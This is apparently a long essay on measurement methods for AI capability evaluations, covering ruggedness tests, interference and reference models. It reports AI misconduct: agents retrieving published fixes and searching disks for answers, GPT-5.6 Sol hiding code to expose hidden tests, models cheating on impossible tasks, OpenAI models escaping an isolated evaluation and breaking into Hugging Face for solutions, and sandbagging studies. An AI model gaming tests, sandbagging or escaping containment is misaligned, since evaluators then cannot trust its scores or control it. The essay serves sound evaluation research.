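The verdict also depends on which alternative settings the team tests. These should be about as far from the protocol's settings as another organisation's are likely to be. If the protocol already uses the best temperature, comparing a higher value with a lower one may show no effect, because both lower the score. Comparing the protocol's temperature with a single alternative avoids this problem. For settings without a scale, such as the judge version, the result applies only to the two versions tested, so it doesn't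 show whether a later update would change the score.

### When settings interact

The main objection to Youden's design is that it cannot separate the effect of a single setting from interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. In the table, the judge version has a plus in exactly the runs where the token budget and the time limit have the same sign. An interaction between the token budget and the time limit would therefore look like an effect of the judge version.

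The invented scores follow a rule in which the judge makes no difference. The model scores about 56% with the full token budget and the full time, and about 48% if either or both are reduced, plus random scatter. A team that relied on the eight runs would wrongly conclude that changing the judge lowers the score by 4.5 points.

In the first eight runs of a pH measurement study that ASTM describes, the depth of the electrode in the liquid seemed to change the reading by 27 thousandths of a pH unit. The laboratory then did eight more runs with every setting reversed (a foldover), and the apparent effect of depth was −16 thousandths. The average of the two was about 6 thousandths, too small to distinguish from the scatter. The apparent depth effect probably came from an interaction between two salts that the chemists had added.

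A foldover works because reversing every setting changes the sign of the pairwise interactions in each estimate but not of the single effects. In the invented example, the second set would show a judge effect of about −4, and the average of the two estimates would be close to zero. Using all 16 runs would also reduce the standard error to 1.0 point. We still couldn't tell which pair of settings interacts, because three pairs share the judge's column.

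Larger fractional designs can separate the pairs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five ingredients of model training in 16 of their 32 combinations, enough to estimate all five single effects and all ten pairwise interactions if more complicated interactions are small. A 12-run Plackett-Burman design is a compromise that, according to *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018), recovers essentially all the important information when no more than four settings matter.

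Vander Heyden and colleagues treat pairwise interactions as negligible in ruggedness tests. That assumption is reasonable for slight changes to a chemical procedure but riskier for language models. In Anand's study, judges that reason before answering returned nothing when the token budget was only large enough for a score, so the effect of the budget depended on the judge. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports that translating each of three documents an agent reads changed how often its attempts broke down, but the effects were not additive. People evaluating AI should probably plan for 16 runs from the start.

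### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

The most detailed test of a single setting is in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). Anthropic staff noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that infrastructure errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment on a server. The server can guarantee the container a minimum amount of these resources and shut it down if it exceeds a limit. Anthropic had used the recommended amount for both, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to end an attempt. The leaderboard's servers allowed such spikes.

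The team then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. The results fell into two ranges:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× the recommendation | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3× to no limit | Fell to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
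| From 1× to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3×, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, so the score hardly moved. Beyond 3×, the success rate rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software packages. In one task, some models begin by installing a full set of data-science tools. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models do the mathematics with the standard library, which needs much less memory.

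Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though the size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. On SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Staff also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but they did not measure this.

For the lower range, a p-value of 0.40 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but there could still be a real effect of just under 2 points, the spread Anthropic reports across moderate configurations. The result of a ruggedness test also depends on which settings are compared. A two-value test of 1× against 3× would probably have shown no significant effect of the resource limit, while a test of 1× against no limit would have shown a 6-point effect.

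Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings agree within noise. It considers a limit of 3× reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

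### Is the setting a nuisance or part of the measurand?

A crash caused by a momentary memory spike is a nuisance, because the score isn't meant to depend on it. But extra memory can also let an agent solve a task in a new way. The scores with and without that memory can then both be correct, because they measure different quantities. In that case, the memory limit belongs in the definition of the measurand, as the temperature does in JCGM's example of the steel rod.

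For a dangerous-capability test, one way to classify a setting is to ask whether it would also constrain an attacker. The judge version would not, so it is a nuisance variable. Memory, time and token budget would, but the attacker chooses them, so a test with tight limits may miss a capability that anyone could bring out by renting a larger server. It makes sense to use generous limits, state them, and report scores at more than one level if the evaluation budget allows.

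Prompt format and temperature are harder to classify. On a leaderboard, format is usually a nuisance, and the average over several reasonable formats is a fair summary. For a safety decision, the attacker's best result may matter more than the average, because an attacker can try many formats and keep the one that works.

It seems better to include in the definition only the settings that the decision depends on, and to put the rest through a ruggedness test. If evaluators wrote every setting into the definition, two organisations would almost never measure the same thing.

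### How much the prompt still matters

Early studies found that prompt format had very large effects on scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that formatting changes could move the accuracy of one open model, Llama-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could also change how models ranked (*State of What Art?*, 2024).

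The effect seems to be much smaller for newer models on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested gpt-oss, an open model from 2025. It varied the prompt and the temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw a similar range when it kept the settings unchanged. With so few questions, though, the comparison could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

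Wording can still matter a lot when a model gives a score. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) examined models that rate research texts. In an extreme case, with Llama 4 Scout, averaging scores over several versions of the prompt instead of using one unlucky version could raise the study's correlation measure from 0.027 to 0.446. The study also found that the best prompt for one model could be poor for another, so giving every model the same prompt does not necessarily treat them equally. Averaging over several prompts is safer, although it takes more model runs.

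A change in wording may also change the question. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how consistently judges respond to differently worded instructions, but nobody independently confirmed that the paired instructions mean the same thing. If they don't, a judge that correctly gives different answers looks unstable. A ruggedness test is therefore safer if it varies layout and wording separately and people check the rewordings first.

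### Why organisations report different scores

Epoch AI traces many of the differences between published scores to decisions that a benchmark's name does not reveal. Four common software packages for running GPQA-Diamond use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. For agents, the harness matters more, and so can the interface through which the evaluator reaches the model:

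| What differed | Benchmark and model | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15% |
| Interface (OpenAI's own figure) | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| Interface (MiniMax's own figure) | tau-bench, which simulates conversations with users | 23 points |

The choice of hosting company can also change an open model's score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One host received the wrong instruction about how much the model should reason, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Such faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because evaluators want to test new models quickly.

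These comparisons probably overstate the errors in Epoch AI's regular published results. In the experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, but it normally resolves nearly all errors before reporting a score. It also averaged only four runs. Still, it is plausible that many settings that seem unimportant individually can together change a score substantially. The Commission's check on all effects together would detect this.

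### Has anyone used these designs on an AI evaluation?

No published AI evaluation appears to have tested its settings with a Youden or Plackett-Burman design, although one may exist under another name. Computer scientists have long known the method. Lilja (2004) taught Plackett-Burman designs for measuring computer performance, and pointed out that testing every combination of five settings with four values each, three times over, would take 3,072 experiments.

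*TCARD* (2026) is probably the closest case to a ruggedness test. It screened 15 optional parts of a prompt, such as worked examples or an instruction to check the answer, using a small open model on 200 school-level mathematics problems. Each prompt contained exactly three of these parts, and each design tested 21 of the 455 possible combinations. However, *TCARD* searched for the parts that affect performance, while a ruggedness test would check whether an existing protocol tolerates small changes.

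Other researchers have tested every combination of a few settings. *EO-Agents* (2026) assigned two language models to three roles, including the judge, in all eight ways to see how much of a quality score depended on which model filled which role. *CAFE* (2026) offers a general framework for such experiments and lists fractional designs as future work, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added setting. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations, lists sensitivity to arbitrary choices of method among the things to report, so a ruggedness table could go there.

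Cost is the likely obstacle for agent evaluations. A team could reduce it by using a random quarter of the tasks, so that 16 runs would cost about as much as four full ones. If tasks vary independently, the SD of a run's score would double from 2 to 4 points, and each estimated effect would have a standard error of 2 points. The study could detect a setting that moves the score by 6 points, as the resource limit did for Anthropic, but would usually miss one that moves it by 2.

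## What besides the capability can move the score?

A ruggedness test varies settings that the evaluator controls, but a score can also change because of something in the model or the tasks, such as a solution the model memorised in training. Laboratories call this interference: something other than the quantity being measured changes the result. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists three main sources of inaccurate results: imprecision, differences specific to the method and differences specific to the specimen. Interference is the third. For example, two patients with the same blood glucose may get different readings because one has taken a lot of vitamin C.

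Routine quality control does not easily catch this kind of error, according to *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues, 2018), the current edition of the CLSI guideline EP07. One likely reason is that control samples usually don't contain the interferent, the substance that distorts the reading.

### The paired experiment

Quam and Westgard, in *Interference and Recovery Experiments*, describe the basic study:

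- The technician splits one patient's sample into two portions.
- One portion gets a small volume of the suspected interferent. The other gets the same volume of plain solvent, so that both are equally diluted.
- The technician measures each portion at least twice and subtracts the averages.
- The technician repeats this with samples from other patients and averages the differences.

In the glucose example, three samples read 111, 107 and 96 mg/dL with the interferent and 100, 94 and 82 mg/dL without it. The average difference is 12.7 mg/dL. The US rules used in the example, which are now stricter, allowed a glucose test an error of 10%, or 11.0 mg/dL at the top of the normal range, so the test failed.

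The first dose should be close to the highest concentration that patients are likely to have. If that has no effect, the study can stop. Otherwise, the laboratory tries lower doses to find the level at which the error becomes unacceptable.

An interferent can raise or lower the score. In a dangerous-capability test, a score that is too high may lead to unnecessary precautions, and one that is too low may hide a hazard.

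The experiment can also test only the interferents someone already suspects. According to CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry*, no practical strategy can find every interferent. Sometimes a laboratory knows only that an assay reads differently in plasma than in serum, not which substance is responsible. This is a matrix effect, interference from the analyte's surroundings as a whole. AI scores show something similar when the entire harness changes. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports 63.6% for Gemini 3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the developer reports 47.6%. Both followed the benchmark's memory and time limits, but so much else may have differed that nobody can attribute the 16-point gap to one cause.

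### Pairs for a language model

For an AI evaluation, the two portions become two runs of the same model on the same tasks, with and without the suspected interferent:

interference = (tasks passed only with it − tasks passed only without it) / number of tasks

| Suspected interferent | Usual direction | Run with it | Run without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers seen in training | Raises | Model trained on text that includes the test | Same model trained without the test |
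| Answers found during the run | Raises | Open web and full project history | Both sealed off |
| Exploitation of the grader | Raises | Grader with a known loophole | Repaired grader |
| Refusals | Lowers | Model with its safeguards | Version without them |
| Output-format failures | Lowers | Strict reading of the output | Tolerant reading of the same output |
| Recognition of the test | Either | Task with signs of being a test | Same task without those signs |

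(Faulty tasks that reject correct answers also lower scores, but they mainly limit the range over which a score is usable.)

### Answers seen in training

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to a laboratory dose-response study. The researchers trained dozens of small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies and improved sharply at around 100. Larger models benefited more from any given number of copies, judging by how well they predicted the test text.

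The models had only 34 to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the threshold of 100 copies may not hold for today's much larger models. Evaluators usually can't repeat this experiment on a finished model, because they can't remove data it has already been trained on. They can compare its scores on the old test with its scores on newly written tasks of the same kind, but a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for contamination.

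### Cursor's audit

Answers that a model finds during a run are easier to study, because the evaluator can block access to them. The most detailed measurement comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 software problems from real projects. The projects' developers have already fixed these problems, and many of the fixes are public.

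Cursor had an AI agent read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The agent did not see which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Usually Opus had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. Less often, it had searched the project's git history for the later change that fixed the bug.

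Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. It replaced the git history with a single snapshot and blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

### Why 63% of successes made a difference of only 14 points

A score of 87.1% corresponds to about 637 solved tasks, and 63% of those is about 401. If the model had needed the published fix for all 401, sealing the environment would have left 236 successes, or 32%. It still solved about 534 tasks. The model could apparently solve roughly 300 of the 401 by itself, but looked up the answers when they were available.

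The size of the interference therefore depends on two quantities:

interference = share of tasks with a retrieved fix × share of those the model would otherwise fail

For Opus 4.8, this is 55% × 26% = 14 points, where 55% is the 401 retrievals as a share of all 731 tasks. The 55% can be found by reading the transcripts, but measuring the 26% requires running the sealed half of the pair. The calculation assumes that sealing did not affect the other tasks.

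Chance doesn't explain the drop. With one attempt per task, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, even without counting the benefit of using the same tasks twice. But 14 points may still be the wrong size for the interference, for several reasons:

- Blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult, so the drop may overstate the effect of retrieved fixes.
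- A fix that the model memorised in training remains available in the sealed run, so 73.0% may still be too high.
- Cursor found that attempts to cheat increased when it told the model to keep working without stopping. The drop thus belongs to a model with a particular prompt.

Cursor also blocked the web and the git history at the same time. Four runs, covering each combination of the two open or blocked, would show how much each contributes to the score and whether a model turns to one when it can't use the other.

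### Independent measurements

Cursor sells its own coding model, Composer, which competes with the models it audited, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Cursor also reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The post gives no error rate for the auditor, but the sealed scores don't depend on the auditor's accuracy.

Other groups have found the same kind of interference. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by researchers at Amazon's cloud division, estimates that the git history in SWE-bench Pro raises scores by up to 6.9% for the affected models. This is compatible with Cursor's larger figure, since Cursor also closed off the web. However, the Amazon team measured 68.5% for Opus 4.8 with the git history still in place, which is lower than Cursor's sealed score. The two teams' set-ups must have differed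 considerably, so neither drop should be treated as a fixed property of the benchmark.

*GameLogicBench* (2026) used the paired design for tasks taken from existing game projects. Four of the five configurations retrieved the original source code when they had network access, and all four scored higher than in their runs without network access.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found much less cheating in its own logs. Cheating produced successful solutions in at least 0.3% of its logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. However, its models, prompts and detection methods differed from Cursor's. NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, also cites earlier work in which blocking the site that hosted many benchmarks cut performance by about 15%.

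Blocking the internet doesn't always keep agents from finding answers. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file accidentally left within reach. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that copied a SWE-bench Pro fix from git history, and stresses that a repair must change the environment the agent actually uses. The team should therefore try to retrieve the answers itself before it trusts the sealed run.

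In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large software projects, three times each, without network access or later git history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one, for example by searching the whole disk for a newer copy of the program. They did so mostly on the harder tasks. No model did so on two of the easiest tasks, which were correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

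Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was checking installed packages while repairing a build system, which is ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's audit of the same model suggests otherwise. Both results can be right, because Gui's harness only let the models read files and propose a plan, and he used different prompts and tasks. An evaluator can't assume that a model that behaves honestly in one harness will do so in another. Sealing may also introduce a small error in the opposite direction if a model uses part of its budget on a hopeless search.

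### Exploiting the grader

The clearest way to detect exploitation of the grader is to set impossible tasks. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These rates don't measure the size of the interference on ordinary tasks, where a model may be able to succeed honestly. To measure that, the evaluator would have to rerun the ordinary tasks with a repaired grader.

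Without such a second run, the result can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator scores the cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an improvement in the score as cheating if it comes from exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

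| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and far above the upper end of the lowest estimate's interval. Repeating the same test more often would narrow that interval but would not show which scoring rule is right. Leaving out the attempts doesn't show this either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. That lack of data is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

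Cursor's figures show why both outer rows are poor estimates. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% with its retrieved fixes counted as failures, and it scored 87.1% with them counted as successes, but it scored 73.0% in the sealed run. METR had no sealed run, and says that none of its three values is a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

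### Label bias in a judge

A grader can interfere even when the model doesn't cheat. In an early version of their experiment, Zhu and Zhang showed a judge an arithmetic problem and part of a solution, and asked whether the final answer would be correct. The judge had to reply A or B. They then repeated the question with the meanings of the letters swapped. This paired experiment reverses the interferent instead of removing it.

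They expressed the judge's confidence in "correct" as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against. If z₁ and z₂ are the log-odds under the two labellings:

signal = (z₁ + z₂) / 2

label bias = (z₁ − z₂) / 2

If the letters made no difference, the bias would be zero apart from noise. Its median over 136 pairs was 0.25, enough to move a solution that the judge would otherwise rate at 50% to 56% under one labelling and 44% under the other.

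The bias also depended on the solution. Its median was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones, so one labelling made the judge look better at telling them apart and the other made it look worse. Swapping the letters tended to reverse the judge's ranking of a problem's candidate solutions (the median rank correlation was −0.63). Yet the median probability moved by only 0.02, within the limit Zhu and Zhang had set, so a team that checked only the probabilities would have missed the problem.

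Asking under both labellings and averaging the log-odds removes most of this interference but takes twice as many queries. In a later set of 1,496 pairs, the judge was just as biased (median 0.31), but the bias cancelled in the average. More complicated interactions between the letters and the question's content may remain.

### What lowers the score

There is much less evidence on interference that lowers scores, although it matters more for dangerous-capability tests. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. The paired experiment would compare the released model with a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called a "railfree" version. The two could have served as this pair, but METR's post doesn't report separate scores for them. There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for a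 current model.

Counting refusals at least limits how much they could have lowered the score. If a model refuses 8% of the tasks, its score can be at most 8 points too low, and probably less, because it would have failed some of those tasks anyway. The same reasoning applies to the retrieved fixes. Comparing a version that refuses with one that doesn't also has a weakness, because developers may remove the refusals by further training, which can also change what the model can do.

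Output-format failures are easiest to isolate when the model gives the right answer in the wrong form. The evaluator can grade the same stored outputs twice, once strictly and once with a more tolerant program, so that only the grading changes. Agents need new runs because a rejected command affects everything that follows. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate ones. It also had trouble when the tool put line numbers in front of the text. A harness that suits one model can lower another's score.

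The effect of a model recognizing the test is the hardest to isolate, because removing the signs of a test usually means rewriting the task or changing its environment, and either could affect the score by itself. Rewriting a second set of tasks just as heavily, but leaving the signs of a test in place, would help by providing a baseline for how much scores change from the rewriting alone.

Recognizing an evaluation could also raise the score. Jain reports that an agent trying to reproduce a bug found the fix already in the installed program. It inferred that someone had solved the problem before and began searching for the published fix. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, but did not measure how this affected the score. If some models use the knowledge to cheat and others to hold back, the average effect across models could be close to zero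 while individual scores are badly wrong.

### When the interference grows with the capability

Quam and Westgard treat interference as a constant error, meaning that a given amount of the interferent shifts the reading by about the same amount whatever the analyte's concentration. If that held for AI tests, an evaluator could measure the shift once and subtract it from every later score. Laboratories don't rely entirely on this assumption, and CLSI's *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (2005), the previous edition of EP07, has a section on testing combinations of analyte and interferent.

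Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, show how badly a constant correction can fail:

| Model, at its highest setting tested | Open (%) | Sealed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.33 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |

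If an evaluator measured the interference on Opus 4.6 and subtracted it from Opus 4.8's score, the corrected score would still be almost 9 points too high. The interference also exaggerates the difference between the two models. Opus 4.8 scores 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment but only 6.0 points higher in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress came from the increase in interference.

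A percentage correction wouldn't work either. Composer 2.5 has the lowest sealed score in the table but the second-largest difference, while GPT-5.5 has a higher sealed score and less than half the difference. This may be because, according to the formula for retrieved fixes, a model gains most if it is good at finding answers and poor at solving the tasks, and the two abilities can improve at different rates. The gain must shrink again as a model becomes able to solve nearly every task without looking up answers.

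Interference that lowers the score could be worse. If a model became better at recognising tests and held back more as its capability grew, the score could stay flat while the capability increased. Nobody has shown that this happens in an ordinary dangerous-capability test, and researchers have so far studied it mainly in models built to hide an ability. If it did happen, a correction measured on an earlier model would not reveal it. It is safer to repeat the paired experiment for every new model, and to remove an interferent where possible instead of correcting for it.

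In a hacking test, even removal may fail, because the test measures the same skill that a model needs to cheat. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. Counting those attempts as failures hides the capability that the test was meant to measure, while counting them as successes credits the models with tasks they never solved. The break-in is better evidence of hacking ability than either score, so an evaluator should report it separately.

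## Can a test be checked on models whose capability is already known?

The paired experiments show how far an interferent moves a score, but not whether the score is right once the interferent is gone. Laboratories check this by measuring samples whose content they already know. Some of these samples are calibrators, which set the assay's scale. Others are controls, which staff run alongside patients' samples to see whether the assay still works. A positive control contains the analyte and should read within a stated range, while a negative control lacks it and should read as empty.

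In *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*, Akinaga, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) describe an assay for LAM, a component of the cell wall of tuberculosis bacteria, in sputum. Its calibrator is LAM purified from the strain used in the BCG vaccine. The positive controls are two solutions measured at about 93 and 33,500 pg/mL. The team also tested sputum from 20 patients without tuberculosis, and all 20 samples were negative.

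The calibrator's concentration came from an older LAM assay. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented chain of comparisons connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step. Here the chain leads back to the older assay. If that assay reads 10% too high, the new one will too, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A reference model has the same weakness if the only evidence of its capability is its score on an older benchmark.

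### Spike recovery and commutability

A laboratory without a reference material can fall back on spike recovery, the share of a known addition that the assay reports back:

recovery = (result with spike − result without) / amount added

*Development of a candidate reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine* (Pineda-Cevallos, Castañón Apilánez and colleagues, 2025) measured recovery for betaine and two other substances that may be linked to stroke. For one of them, TMAO, the measured concentration in the serum was 1.09 micrograms per gram. After about 0.98 was added, it was 2.07, so recovery was close to 100%. Over six days and several concentrations, average recoveries for the three substances ranged from 99.8% to 100.9%.

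A spike tests only the steps that come after it. Akinaga and colleagues added LAM to sputum extract after the heating step that exposes the LAM in the bacteria, so their spiked samples couldn't show how well that step works on real sputum.

The added substance must also behave in the assay as the natural one does, a requirement called commutability. To test it, a laboratory measures patients' samples and the reference material with two methods. If the second method reads 10% higher than the first on patients' samples but 40% higher on the reference, the reference is not commutable, and using it to calibrate the second method would make patients' results wrong.

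Even small differences can cause this kind of problem. Pineda-Cevallos and colleagues also added a heavier version of each substance to every sample, to calculate the concentration from the ratio of the two versions. The heavier betaine contained heavy hydrogen, and it came through the first separation column about one second apart from ordinary betaine. The recovery of betaine ranged from 35% to 204%, depending on which portion of the outflow the team analysed. The heavier TMAO contained heavy carbon and came through at the same time as ordinary TMAO, and nearly all recoveries were between 94% and 105%.

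### Candidate reference models

Five kinds of reference could play these roles in an AI evaluation:

| Reference | How testers know its capability | What that knowledge depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model | It shows the ability when it gets the password | The password gives no help with the task, and the locking did no damage |
| Model with an added skill | Its trainers taught it the skill | The training worked, which only another test can confirm |
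| Model trained on filtered data | Its trainers removed the subject from the training text | The filter missed very little |
| Frozen open-weight model | Many people have tested the same file | The earlier tests were right |
| People of known skill | They have qualifications or a track record | These reflect the skill that the test measures |

**Password-locked models.** In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. The locked model stands in for one whose ability testers have failed to bring out. Testers may fail because a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments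 in which models sandbagged without explicit instructions.

The model's score with the password serves as the known value, provided that the password doesn't help with the task itself. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translation: a model that translates well when asked to imitate a professional translator already had the ability, but if it needs a French–English dictionary in the prompt, the prompt supplied the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made this a formal rule. Its locked models also had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test, by a statistically significant margin. The score with the password is still only a minimum for what the model can do, because better elicitation might raise it.

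**Models trained on filtered data.** For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on versions with documents removed if they covered biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The models have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so a filtered model can serve as a blank for this knowledge and the unfiltered model as a positive control.

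The blank can expose faults in the test. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on a public set of four-option questions on the subject. Random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore nearly match one that had learned it. When the team assessed each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

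A low score doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, since a locked model also scores low. Retraining helps tell the two apart. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models that had learned the biology and then been trained to suppress it. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly brought back the suppressed knowledge but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since that text couldn't have taught the biology, the suppressed models must still have had it. The filtered models were also quite resistant to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the biology.

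Such a model works as a blank only under stated conditions. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they might not qualify as blanks if given web access. They are also small models that answer single questions, so they can't serve as blanks for a long hacking task. Making a blank for that task would take a new training run.

**Models with an added skill.** Retraining a filtered model on the removed subject is a kind of spike, as was adding a known number of copies of test questions to the training data in the contamination study. A chemist who spikes a sample knows how much protein was added, but the trainers know only how much text they added, and doubling the text doesn't double the model's skill.

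Putting the information in the prompt comes closer to adding a weighed amount. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the summaries. Each summary contains the answer, so a model that read perfectly would get every question right. In an invented example, a model scores 30% without the summaries and 86% with them, so recovery is (86 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 80%. This shows how well the test detects what a model reads during the test, which may differ from how well it detects what the model learned in training.

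Anyone can save the weights of an open-weight model and test the same model again years later. The model's capability is known only through earlier tests, so it is similar to the LAM calibrator. Saving the weights doesn't keep the server or the harness the same, and changes in either can change the score.

Researchers can also use a frozen model to check the testers. Taylor and colleagues gave their testers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a model known to be performing normally. One of the models under investigation was a copy of it with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The testers found many of the copy's behaviours suspicious, partly because they expected a larger model to do better. Laboratories can catch the same kind of bias by sending staff one sample under two labels.

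**People of known skill.** If experienced security researchers score no better than beginners on a set of hacking tasks, something is probably wrong with the tasks or the grader. But people are unlikely to be commutable with language models. People get tired and read slowly, while a model may fail because of a tool's output format. Human results can support the choice of tasks, but they don't show how much of a model's ability a harness brings out.

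### A worked recovery

Suppose a locked model scores 60% with the password and 12% without it. The testers don't have the password. They train the model on a few correct answers, and it then scores 48%. The amount to recover is the difference between the first two scores:

recovery = (48 − 12) / (60 − 12) = 36 / 48 = 75%

The elicitation brought back three quarters of the missing performance. If the test has only 100 tasks, this figure has a standard error of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 100%. With 1,000 tasks it would be about 67% to 83%. (This treats the three scores as independent. Using the same tasks each time usually narrows the interval.)

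Some of the 36 points may also come from something the training taught the model. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration raised the scores of two ordinary models by 10 points on one test each. If 10 of the 36 points came from this effect, the true recovery would be 26 / 48, or 54%. The effect was extreme in noughts and crosses, where one demonstration brought most models close to 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

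Recovery can therefore exceed 100%. On a set of hacking challenges, one of the locked models scored 13 points higher with the password but about 36 points higher after training on one demonstration, a recovery of about 277%. The password evidently didn't bring out everything the model could do after training, so the known value was too low.

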